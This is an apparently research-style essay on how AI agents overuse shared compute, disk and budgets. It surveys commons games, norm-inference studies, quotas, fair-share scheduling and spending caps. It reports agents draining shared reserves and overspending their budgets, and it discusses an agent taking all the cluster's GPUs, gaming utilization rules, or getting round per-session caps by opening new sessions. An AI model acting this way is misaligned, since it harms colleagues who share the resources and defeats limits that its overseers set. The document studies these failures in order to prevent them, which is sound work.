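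An agent that asks more often than the others is more likely to get the next opening. Once they all do this, none has an advantage and the system uses its capacity to refuse requests. The models had probably learned from programmers' advice that 30 requests a second is excessive, so I expect that not knowing the norm explains less of their behavior than having no way to agree on a slower rate.

Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on common practices could help, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates. Anthropic presents the run as an example and gives no general rate.

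Anthropic attributes failures like this to agents varying much less than people do. When 30 agents built on the same model started a programming project at the same moment, 18 of them independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Similarly, if one agent makes a poor decision about a resource, many others are likely to make it too.

Similar agents tend to make the same mistakes, which add up instead of partly cancelling out. Suppose each of *n* agents misses its fair share by a typical amount σ. If the errors are random and independent, the total is typically off by σ√*n*. If every agent makes the same error, the total is off by *n*σ, which is ten times as much for 100 agents.

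In GovSim's lake, the excess also compounds. If one agent catches 11 tons and another 9, the total stays at 50 and the lake stays full. If all five catch 11, only a tenth more than their share, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month.

Acting alike can also be harmless, as long as the agents' total use stays below the limit. In Rehm's plentiful lake, all five runs with GPT-5.4 Mini agents succeeded, and the results are consistent with every agent catching exactly the 7 units it needed each round. In the scarce version, all five of that model's runs ended after seven rounds. When the limit falls below what the agents usually take, none of them behaves differently enough to make up the difference.

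Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested how identical agents can avoid making the same choice. Two copies of a model had to divide eight targets between them without communicating, and got nothing when they picked the same one. If both choose with the same probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₈, they collide with probability *p*₁² + … + *p*₈², which is at least one in eight. With identical descriptions and no randomness in their output, the agents finished the task in 0.7% of runs. Adding randomness raised this to at most 12.7%. Calling one agent the leader and the other the follower raised it to 100%, even without randomness.

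The same study ran GovSim without conversation, using five copies of Qwen3.5-35B. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. Asking each agent to predict the others' actions raised this only to 32.2%, because agents that expected the others to harvest took that as a reason to harvest first. When each agent worked out a division of the resource and took the part that matched its label, the resource lasted 85.2% of the rounds. These agents could evidently coordinate without talking, but Yuan and colleagues had supplied the idea that this kind of resource should be divided into shares.

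On the cluster, eight copies of the same agent might each see 64 free GPUs on Friday evening and decide that 16 is a modest request. Together they would ask for 128. If each then decided to wait until 3 a.m., when the cluster is usually quiet, all eight would submit their jobs at the same time. Numbering the researchers and giving each one first claim on a different set of 8 GPUs would solve this, as long as every agent used the same numbering.

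### From stated rules to unstated limits

In most of these games, the researchers explain how the resource works, so agents can calculate the sustainable total. An agent that manages the lake perfectly might still take all 64 GPUs, because it has no such way to work out what colleagues would object to.

The games come closer to unstated limits when agents have to decide how to divide the resource. GovSim's rules imply that five agents can take 50 tons in total, but not that each should take 10. The agents have to supply that norm themselves or agree on it.

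Failure in these games is more informative than success. The energy agents knew that their reserve was finite and that others needed it, and they still drained it. Knowing in general that a resource is limited is therefore not enough to make agents hold back. This weakens the view that agents overuse things mainly because nobody has mentioned the other users. The agents also had a selfish reason to hold back, since they would need the reserve later. An agent that won't need the resource after its task ends has no such reason, so it might show less restraint.

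But the games may exaggerate how selfish agents are. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told each agent to protect its own supply, whereas a researcher who asks her agent for the best settings by Monday hasn't told it to put her ahead of her colleagues. Agents also can't use a surplus after the game ends, so the games can't show whether an agent would collect resources for unrelated purposes.

A variation on the energy study could separate the possible causes of the overuse. Researchers could tell half the groups how much each agent could sustainably request, and let half of the informed groups and half of the uninformed groups talk before every round. If the number alone ended the overuse, the agents had misjudged the limit. If they held back only when they had the number and could talk, they had needed some assurance about the others. If they overused the reserve even then, they were knowingly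 taking too much. To test an unstated limit, the researchers would then remove the number from the instructions and leave only traces of it, such as usage records and old messages between the households.

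## Inferring a limit from other users and from the surroundings

Nobody has told the agent in the running example how many GPUs it may use, but it can look for evidence before it submits anything. The scheduler keeps records of past jobs, old scripts show how people usually run their jobs, and the disk shows what they keep and what they delete.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
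|---|---|---|
| Other users' consumption | How much people take when they have work to run | They may have had little work, or they may all be overusing |
| Default settings, such as a job template that requests 8 GPUs | What somebody thought an ordinary job needs | The default may come from the software's maker, who knows nothing about this group |
| Documentation and old messages | What people have asked of one another, and why | The group may have changed its mind without editing the page |
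| How full the resource is | How soon further use would hurt someone | It leaves out work that people are still planning |
| Complaints and sanctions, such as a cancelled job | What people object to | The agent may not know which rule it broke, and silence may mean that nobody noticed |

Written requests usually deserve the most weight. If someone wrote last spring "please leave some GPUs for the rest of us", the agent has direct evidence of an objection. Many groups have no such message, so the agent often has to combine weaker evidence.

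### How colleagues' usage changes the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence. The agent compares how likely each observation would be if the norm existed with how likely it would be if the norm didn't.

Suppose the agent is considering the norm "use at most 8 GPUs" and starts out thinking it is as likely as not. It then sees that none of the seven colleagues used more than 8 at once during the past month. If the norm exists, each colleague has a 95% chance of staying within it, because people occasionally break norms. If it doesn't, each still has a 60% chance of using 8 or fewer, because many jobs are small. Each colleague therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and all seven together give

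odds = 1 × (0.95/0.60)⁷ ≈ 24.9

The agent's belief in the norm is then 24.9/25.9, or about 96%.

This result depends heavily on the 60%. If the colleagues had little work last month, perhaps 90% of them would have stayed at or below 8 GPUs without any norm. The odds are then only (0.95/0.90)⁷ ≈ 1.46, and the belief falls to 59%. If the agent doesn't know whether the month was quiet and thinks both possibilities equally likely, its belief should be about 73%. A quiet month affects all seven colleagues, so their usage doesn't provide seven independent pieces of evidence. A snapshot of a busy afternoon would also be misleading, because seven people sharing 64 GPUs can use only about 9 each on average, with or without a norm.

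A colleague who could use more and doesn't is much better evidence. Suppose one has 30 jobs waiting and runs them on 8 GPUs while others stand idle. If people do this 95% of the time when there is an 8-GPU norm and 10% of the time when there isn't, seeing one such colleague should raise the agent's estimate that the norm exists from 50% to about 90%. The agent should still check that 8 isn't just the job template's default.

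### Agents that learn norms by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that make this kind of inference in a simulated orchard. The agents eat apples for reward, and the apples grow back more slowly when a nearby river is dirty. A newcomer learns the local norms as follows:

1. It starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a low probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land. Others are obligations, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30% polluted.
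2. For each candidate norm *ν*, it calculates how good each action *a* would be for another agent that wants apples but also cares about keeping *ν*. This gives a value *Q*(*a*, *ν*).
3. It assumes that the other agent chooses *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*, *ν*)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen.
4. After seeing what the other agent does, it multiplies its belief in *ν* by the probability of that action under *ν*, and rescales.
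5. It follows a norm once its belief passes a threshold.

The planning in step 2 lets the newcomer recognise restraint. An agent that walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land has given up a reward, and a norm would explain why.

When a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, it learned an average of 83% of them after 300 steps. However, only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. When the experienced agents followed one norm, only 6% were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace some of these errors to "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, newcomers inferred a rule against moving when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. Some false norms also overlapped with real ones. Similarly, an agent that sees colleagues using 8 GPUs may infer limits of 8, 10 and 12, although the group has at most one of them.

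Prohibitions were easier to pass on than obligations. In runs where new agents gradually replaced old ones, a prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The group forgot its obligations, sometimes even when agents lived for 600 steps. One reason is that agents seldom saw anyone carry out an obligation. An agent on the cluster may likewise learn "don't take every GPU", which it can see others following all day, more easily than "delete your checkpoints when you've finished".

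Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities, though they didn't use one themselves. This would help on a cluster, because nobody can write out every possible norm and a language model already contains a good deal of information about how laboratories share machines.

### When everyone is doing it

The main objection to these inferences comes from Bicchieri's distinction between what people do and what they think others should do. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites research showing that behaviour adults approve of tends to be more common than behaviour they don't, so frequency is some evidence of approval. But frequency is misleading when people overuse a resource and regret it. If each of the seven colleagues has taken 40 GPUs at some point in the past month, their usage will count strongly against a limit of 8 in the calculation above, even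 if they all wish everyone would stop. The orchard agents would make the same mistake, because they assume others mostly comply with whatever the norms are.

Records can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on older texts may perpetuate obsolete norms, and an agent could do the same by averaging five years of usage records.

The problem gets worse when agents submit most of the jobs. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents to copy. The learners still converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. On a cluster, agents that read one another's records could settle on a limit that no person wants, or conclude that there is no limit. I would therefore give more weight to jobs that people submitted themselves, and the most weight to anything people wrote.

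### Complaints, punishments and silence

Sanctions are more direct evidence of what people object to. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed reinforcement learning agents that learn from sanctions. The agents can "zap" one another, which freezes the target for a while. A zap counts as disapproval, and passing up a chance to zap counts as approval.

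Each agent trains a classifier Ψ, which looks at a situation *c* and estimates the probability that someone would punish the behaviour in it. Training minimises the error

*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

where *M* is the number of chances to punish, and *z* is 1 if an agent took the chance and 0 if it didn't. The agents also get a small bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier expects the group to punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

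In one of the two test games, berries grow faster when most of them are the same colour, but the agents prefer different colours and would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier settled on one colour more consistently than groups without it, and earned more. Some settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. An agent can therefore learn accurately what its group punishes and still enforce a norm that nobody would choose.

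Treating silence as approval makes sense in this game, because an agent has a chance to punish only when its target is within range. On a cluster at the weekend, most colleagues don't know what the agent is doing, so it shouldn't take their silence as permission. Suppose a colleague is equally likely to mind or not, and would complain 80% of the time if she minded and noticed. If she is sure to notice, her silence lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to 17%. If she has only a 10% chance of noticing, her silence lowers it only to 48%.

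Sanctions are especially useful when harm is delayed. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) put eight learning agents in a world with a poisonous berry. The poison took 100 steps to work and then cut the value of later berries from 4 points to 1. Agents on their own never learned to avoid it, because the effect came too long after the cause. In a second version, eating the berry visibly marked the agent, and others earned points for punishing marked agents. The agents first learned to punish, and then learned to avoid the berry. They learned faster when the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, which gave them more practice at punishing.

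A disk that fills up over a weekend causes a similarly delayed harm, and a complaint on Friday night would connect the problem to its cause. But Köster and colleagues built the taboos into the environment, so their agents learned to enforce and obey rules without working out what the group's rules should be.

### What people have left behind

An agent can also learn from the state of the place it enters, even if it never sees anyone act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it on purpose.

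Their method considers many possible sets of preferences *θ* and asks how likely each would have been to produce the state *s*₀ that the robot finds. The probability is a sum over all the ways people could have acted beforehand:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(past actions and states ending in *s*₀ | *θ*)

The robot picks the *θ* that makes *s*₀ most likely and adds these preferences, with a suitable weight, to the goal it was given.

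Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. A robot told only to reach a door went round a vase, and in another room it avoided stepping on a moving toy train. A simpler robot that tried to keep everything unchanged broke the train, because a broken train stays still. In a third test, a person had already used one of two batteries to keep the train running. The robot inferred that it could use the other, while robots that penalised side effects in general left the battery alone and let the train stop. This distinction between using something up for an accepted purpose and damaging it matters for shared resources.

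Similarly, if the eight researchers' disk has stayed usable for years without quotas, they must have been deleting files or saving few of them. An agent could infer from this that they care about free space.

However, the method can't detect preferences that nobody needed to act on. When the vase stood far from the person's route but directly on the robot's, the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers didn't tell it where the person had started, because it then considered routes on which the person could have broken the vase. Similarly, if an agent submits several hundred trials in a minute, its colleagues may have left no trace of how they feel about this, because none of them could have submitted that many by hand.

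The method also required a complete model of how each small world worked and a list of features written by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its algorithm reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. Neither study used language models.

### Counting what others can still do

The agent could also skip the search for a norm and consider directly how its actions affect other people. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. In the version that only penalises harm, an agent that finishes its task in state *s*′ gets

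*α*₁*r*₁ + *γα*₂ Σ *P*(*V*) min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀))

Here *r*₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, and each *V* is a guess, with probability *P*(*V*), about how well someone else could do from a given state. *γ* is the usual discount factor for later rewards, and the "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, *s*₀, but gains nothing extra for leaving them better off.

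In one experiment, two agents each needed the same key to build a box. The researchers gave the first agent a share of the other's reward while both agents worked. The scores are negative because the agents lose a point for every step.

| Weight on the other agent | First agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

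When the first agent gave almost no weight to the other agent, it left with the key. Returning the key would have lost it 1 point and saved the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. Many cases of overuse probably look like this. For example, an agent that keeps only the latest checkpoint of each run gives up very little and leaves its colleagues with a working disk.

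This approach looks at consequences, so it doesn't copy overuse from the records. But the agent needs good estimates of what other people want to do, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open where these would come from. They also note that an agent might put off finishing to avoid the penalty at the end. The formula wouldn't account for people's objections to a colleague taking far more than a fair share when nobody loses any work. The experiments used simple learning agents in grid worlds and no language models.

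### Can language models infer a hidden norm?

Two studies from late 2026 tested language models on norms they couldn't have known beforehand, unlike benchmarks of unstated requirements, where ordinary common sense is often enough.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with 5 to 9 other agents. The model had 200 steps to work out an arbitrary norm, such as how to queue or which door to use, while a red cross marked any agent that broke it. The model then received new tasks in which the shortest route always broke the norm, and it succeeded if it completed the task without a violation. Of the 50 norms, 11 were about allocation, including caps on how many agents could use something.

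| | All norms | Allocation norms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 84.8% |
| People, best attempt at each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 67.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out what the norm was. This supports the view that agents overuse shared resources because they miss the norm, at least for agents that have no reason to resist a limit. The allocation scores come from only 33 attempts per model, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models.

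Models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but dropped it only after being penalized itself. The calculation with the seven colleagues relies entirely on others' compliance, the evidence these models use worst, so an agent like this would probably discover the limit on the cluster by exceeding it.

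Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, gave models feedback that was less explicit. A newcomer joined other agents in discussing exam questions. The others shared their answers only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble"; otherwise they replied "No response." Access to past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, even when it used a leading model. A separate step that compared the newcomer's message with the others' and edited it helped considerably.

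But these agents also copied habits unrelated to the rule. When one member of the group had a favourite symbol, the newcomer often adopted it too. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy less when copying has a downside, but the models kept doing it. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. An agent on the cluster might similarly copy how colleagues name their jobs, or what time they submit them, as faithfully as it copies the limit.

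Both studies used arbitrary norms so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Limits on compute usually have a reason that a model can guess, such as leaving room for others, so agents may do better on a real cluster than these scores suggest. But they would also get less feedback there, because real colleagues don't mark every violation with a red cross.

### Training models to infer norms

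Li and colleagues also tried to train this ability. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, using four kinds of exercise.

| Training exercise | Success on new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's action is allowed | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge others' actions | 13.7% |

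The best result was 7 successes in 51 attempts. The model improved on the exercises but still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents. Larger models might gain more, and it might also help to reward a model specifically for learning from other people's restraint. For instance, developers could simulate a cluster whose usage records imply a different limit each time, and score the model on whether it stays within that limit on its first attempt.

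Another approach is to have a separate model infer the limit. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) trains one model to write down the cultural norms that apply to a situation and passes them to other models, which need no further training. On the cluster, such a model could read the records and messages and add a line like "people here rarely use more than 8 GPUs at once" to every agent's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score when it knew the norm suggests that agents would mostly comply. They would presumably comply with a mistaken line too, but the eight researchers could read and correct it more easily than a belief that an agent forms on its own.

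## Quotas, budgets and prices

The eight researchers could state a limit instead of leaving agents to infer one. A hard quota is a cap, such as 8 GPUs each, beyond which the system refuses further use. A soft quota is a cap that users can exceed, but with a consequence such as a warning or a later place in the queue. A budget is a stated amount that an agent may use on a task, such as "use at most 500 GPU-hours", and the system may or may not enforce it. A price is a charge per unit, so each user decides how much use is worth paying for.

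### How systems divide a resource

A token bucket limits how fast a client can send requests. Its tokens are permits, not the tokens of text that models process. Suppose the bucket starts full with 100 permits and refills at 10 a second. Each request uses one permit, and the system refuses requests while the bucket is empty. An agent that sends 30 requests a second drains the bucket by 20 permits a second, so the bucket is empty after 5 seconds and 150 requests. From then on, only 10 of every 30 requests succeed. Over *t* seconds, a client can get at most 100 + 10*t* requests through, so the bucket allows short bursts but holds the sustained rate to about 10 a second.

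Research clusters often use a soft quota called fair-share. Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the manual for a common scheduler, explains that fair-share never cuts anyone off. People who have used less than their share go first, and the jobs of those who have used more run when the machine would otherwise be idle. The classic formula is

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*)

where *U* is a person's fraction of recent use and *S* is the fraction the group has assigned to that person. Each of the eight researchers has *S* = 1/8. Someone responsible for an eighth of recent use gets *F* = 0.5, and someone who has used nothing gets 1. If one researcher's agent has been the only user all weekend, *U* is 1 and her factor is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. In Slurm's sample settings, this factor is worth up to 10,000 points and waiting time at most 1,000. A colleague who logs in on Saturday would therefore go ahead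 of the agent's several hundred trials.

At Arizona State University, a person's fairshare factor halves for every 10,000 core-hours they have used, according to ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. The record of that use halves every week, so old use gradually stops counting. Fair Tree replaced the classic formula as Slurm's default in version 19.05, but administrators can still choose the classic one.

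Fair-share reorders waiting jobs but doesn't affect running ones, unless the administrator lets new jobs interrupt old ones. If the agent's trials last 20 minutes and end at evenly spaced times, one of the 64 GPUs comes free every 19 seconds, and a colleague can get 8 in two and a half minutes. With twelve-hour trials, she would wait an hour and a half, or up to twelve hours if the trials had all started together.

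An equal share is harder to define when jobs need different things. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed looking at each user's dominant resource, which is the one of which that user holds the largest fraction. Their example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so memory is her dominant resource, at 4/18 or 2/9 per task. Each of Bob's needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so his is processors, at 1/3 per task. The scheduler always starts the next task for whoever has the smaller dominant share. (The names are added here, and Ann wins the opening tie.)

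| Next task | Ann's dominant share | Bob's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| Bob | 2/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 13 GB |
| Ann | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 9 GB |
| Bob | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 8 GB |
| Ann | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4 GB |

Both end with two thirds of the resource they need most. Neither could have gained by lying about what their tasks needed, which matters because people do lie to schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept utilization high, for example at 80%, so users ran pointless loops to reach that level. An agent that treats a quota as an obstacle could find the same trick.

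### Finding a limit by backing off

Computers on the internet share links without anyone telling them how fast they may send. An overloaded link drops some of the data packets sent over it. In 1986, machines that kept resending lost packets nearly brought parts of the network to a halt. Van Jacobson's "Congestion Avoidance and Control" (1988) reports that one connection slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. In the classic version of the remedy, a sender puts about one more packet in transit each round trip while everything arrives, and halves its rate when a packet goes missing.

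These two rules also even out the shares. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per round trip, and one sender has 80 of them and another has 20. The gap stays at 60 while both add one packet at a time, but falls to 30 when both halve their share. After five halvings the gap is below 2, although neither sender knows the link's capacity or how many others are using it.

An agent could treat the cluster in the same way. It might start with 8 GPUs, add 4 every half hour while nobody is waiting, and halve its use as soon as a colleague's job has to queue. This would put idle GPUs to use over a quiet weekend without any quota. But the method needs an early warning that does little harm. A lost packet causes a delay of a fraction of a second, while a failed write to a full disk can destroy a day of a colleague's training, so for storage the agent would have to watch the free space instead. The method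 also works only if everyone shows restraint. A sender that ignores losses crowds out the rest, and one that opens ten connections gets roughly ten senders' share of the link. A researcher who started ten agents would gain a similar advantage on the cluster.

### When a price works better than a quota

The standard analysis of this choice dates from 1974. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, starts from the observation that a fully informed planner could reach the same result with either. The difference appears when the planner is unsure of users' costs. Weitzman wrote about producing a good, and the argument carries over to compute if the good is GPUs left free for others. Let *b* be how fast the value of another GPU falls as its user takes more, *d* how fast the harm to colleagues rises, and σ² the variance of the administrator's error about the user's value. The expected advantage of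 a price over a quota is then

Δ = σ²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

A price is better when *b* is larger than *d*, and a quota when *d* is larger.

For example, suppose a researcher's *x*th GPU for the weekend is worth either $60 − *x* or $40 − *x* to her, depending on how promising her project is. The administrator knows only that the two are equally likely. If every GPU she takes costs her colleagues $20 in delays, she should have 40 GPUs in the promising case and 20 in the other. Charging her $20 per GPU leads her to take those amounts. The best fixed quota is 30, which is off by 10 GPUs in either case and loses $50 of value.

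Now suppose the cluster is nearly full, so the thirtieth GPU costs colleagues $20 and each further one costs $3 more than the last. The right numbers of GPUs are then 32.5 and 27.5. A quota of 30 loses only $12.50, but a price of $20 loses $112.50 because the researcher still takes 40 or 20.

On a quiet cluster, another job delays hardly anyone, so harm barely rises with use and a price works better than a quota. Near full load, waiting times climb steeply and a quota is safer. Disk space is a more extreme case, because the harm comes all at once when it runs out. Weitzman recommends setting quantities wherever a small error in the total does great damage.

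With several users, a price has the further advantage of moving GPUs to whoever values them most. In Weitzman's formula for *n* users whose needs vary independently, the weight on *d* is divided by *n*, so with eight independent researchers, harm could rise much more steeply before a quota became preferable. This advantage disappears when everyone's needs rise together, as they might before a conference deadline or when eight copies of one agent make the same plan.

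A price restrains an agent only if the agent, or somebody watching the bill, takes the cost into account. Many academic clusters are free for their users, who therefore see no bill. Weitzman noticed that companies almost never allocate resources internally by price. A group could instead give each researcher the same number of compute credits and charge more credits at busy times. The agents would then need to judge whether a trial is worth its credits.

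### Budgets in the prompt and budgets that systems enforce

The easiest way to impose a budget is to write it in the agent's instructions. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared this with enforcing the budget in software, using 765 tasks that required outside tools. Each task had a budget of 50 units, and each tool cost between 5 and 50 units per call. Some agents received no cost information, and others saw the prices and their spending so far. In other versions, a program blocked any call that would exceed the budget. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

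| | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Costs in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| Enforced by a search that drops unaffordable plans | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Enforced by INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

INTENT, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, forecasts an agent's spending as well as enforcing its budget. Before each paid call, small models simulate the rest of the agent's plan, assuming every call succeeds. INTENT then divides each price by the estimated chance of success, because agents tend to retry until a call works. A call that costs 10 units and works half the time therefore counts as 20. If the agent can't afford the call, or if half the estimated total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the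 call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can choose again.

Enforcement alone seems to help less than the bottom row suggests. With costs in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini solved about 46% of the tasks on which it stayed within budget, close to the 44.9% it solved under the plainer enforced search. Blocking overspending seems to have helped mainly by preventing disqualification, while INTENT's extra gain came from better advice about which calls to make. Both models are small and much less capable than those of late 2026, so newer models may overspend less often.

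In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) separated stating a budget from enforcing it. Their agents repaired short faulty programs. The main comparison used Qwen3-Coder-30B on 136 programs, with four runs each. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. One group worked under the cap with an unrelated sentence in the prompt, to check whether adding any sentence changes the results.

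| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that knew of the cap but faced no enforcement used six times the permitted amount on average. Most of those tokens went into 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000. Enforcement ended such runs early and reduced the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold, but it also cut short some runs that would have succeeded. When the system enforced the cap, telling agents about it made no reliable difference compared with giving them the unrelated sentence. However, a cap of two attempts leaves little to plan, and a stronger model with a larger budget might use the information better.

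These results cast some doubt on the claim that agents economize once they are told the limit. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed the norms it was told about, but those norms concerned single actions, such as which door to use. Keeping to a budget requires an agent to track its total use and stop when the budget runs out, even if the task is unfinished.

### Spending caps in current products

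Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced limits. *Task budgets* describes a setting that gives Claude a token budget for a whole task and a running countdown, so that it can finish tidily before the budget runs out. The page calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting strictly limits the output of each request, but not of the whole task, which can include many requests.

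A developer can set a maximum cost for one session of Anthropic's hosted agents (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*). The session pauses when it reaches the cap, and the developer can then raise, lower or remove it. Avilla writes that the feature exists because an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost".

Docker's agent software lets a user cap the money, tokens or working time a run can use, according to the manual page *Budget*. A run that exceeds a cap stops with a message naming the limit. No caps are set by default. Docker warns that a cap covers only one session and that a new session starts with a fresh allowance, so an agent able to open sessions could get around it.

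Cloud companies offer broader caps. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent, lists account-wide limits at Amazon's AWS, organisation-wide limits at OpenAI and per-workspace limits at Anthropic. It also notes that some tools check the total only after a call has finished, so every session can exceed the limit by one call. A system can avoid this by reserving the most a call could cost before it starts and refunding the unused amount afterwards.

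All these caps protect whoever pays for the model, but they do much less for people who share other machines with the agent. A $50 cap on model spending would never have interrupted the agent in Pakhomov and colleagues' optimizer comparison, because nearly all of the cost was GPU time. The same cap might not interrupt the agent that takes all 64 GPUs for the weekend.

### Whether quotas make inferring norms unnecessary

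A defender of quotas could say that the simple solution to unstated limits is to state them. An enforced quota works whether an agent has missed a norm, is overriding a known limit to complete its task or is seeking power, as long as the agent can't change the quota. An administrator can set one in an afternoon, while developers have made little progress in training models to infer norms. On this view, a group that cares about a limit it hasn't enforced should change its settings to enforce it.

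For GPUs and disk space this is largely right. An 8-GPU quota would have prevented the weekend takeover, and a 375 GB quota for each researcher would have kept any one agent from using up the disk's last 3 TB. But a quota covers only what somebody measures. Slurm's manual gives the example of a job that asks for one processor and all the memory on a 16-processor machine. If the system counts only processors, it charges the job for one, although nobody else can use the other fifteen. Few groups measure the administrator's attention, so an agent that stays within every quota can still send the administrator a hundred messages.

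A quota is also a poor substitute for a rule that depends on circumstances, such as "use what's idle, and give it back when one of us needs it". Slurm's developers advise against hard limits on accumulated use because they can leave a cluster idle. Fair-share scheduling comes closer to that rule, but it doesn't account for a colleague's paper being due tonight, or for the fact that the agent's twelve-hour trials could have been twenty-minute ones. An administrator who tries to write down more of these cases gets closer to writing out the norm that the agent was supposed to infer.

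### Whether a cap becomes an entitlement

Stating a limit can also make people less restrained. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. They removed it at the start of week 17. The table gives average late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the study's figures for each centre.

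| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

People often explain this result by saying that parents who had felt guilty about being late now felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also emphasise what parents learned from the fine. Before it, parents didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, so they held back. The fine led them to think a small charge was the worst that could happen, and removing it didn't restore their uncertainty.

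Fines don't always have this effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced a fine. The town had consulted parents and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All 32 centres adopted the fine together, so other changes that year may have contributed.

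The explanation based on information could apply to an AI agent, though the one based on guilt may not. An agent that reads "maximum 16 GPUs per user" learns something about what the group tolerates, and may conclude that using 16 is always fine, even when colleagues are waiting. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids this confusion by treating a budget as a limit on work that some other rule already permits, so the budget itself "does not authorize that work".

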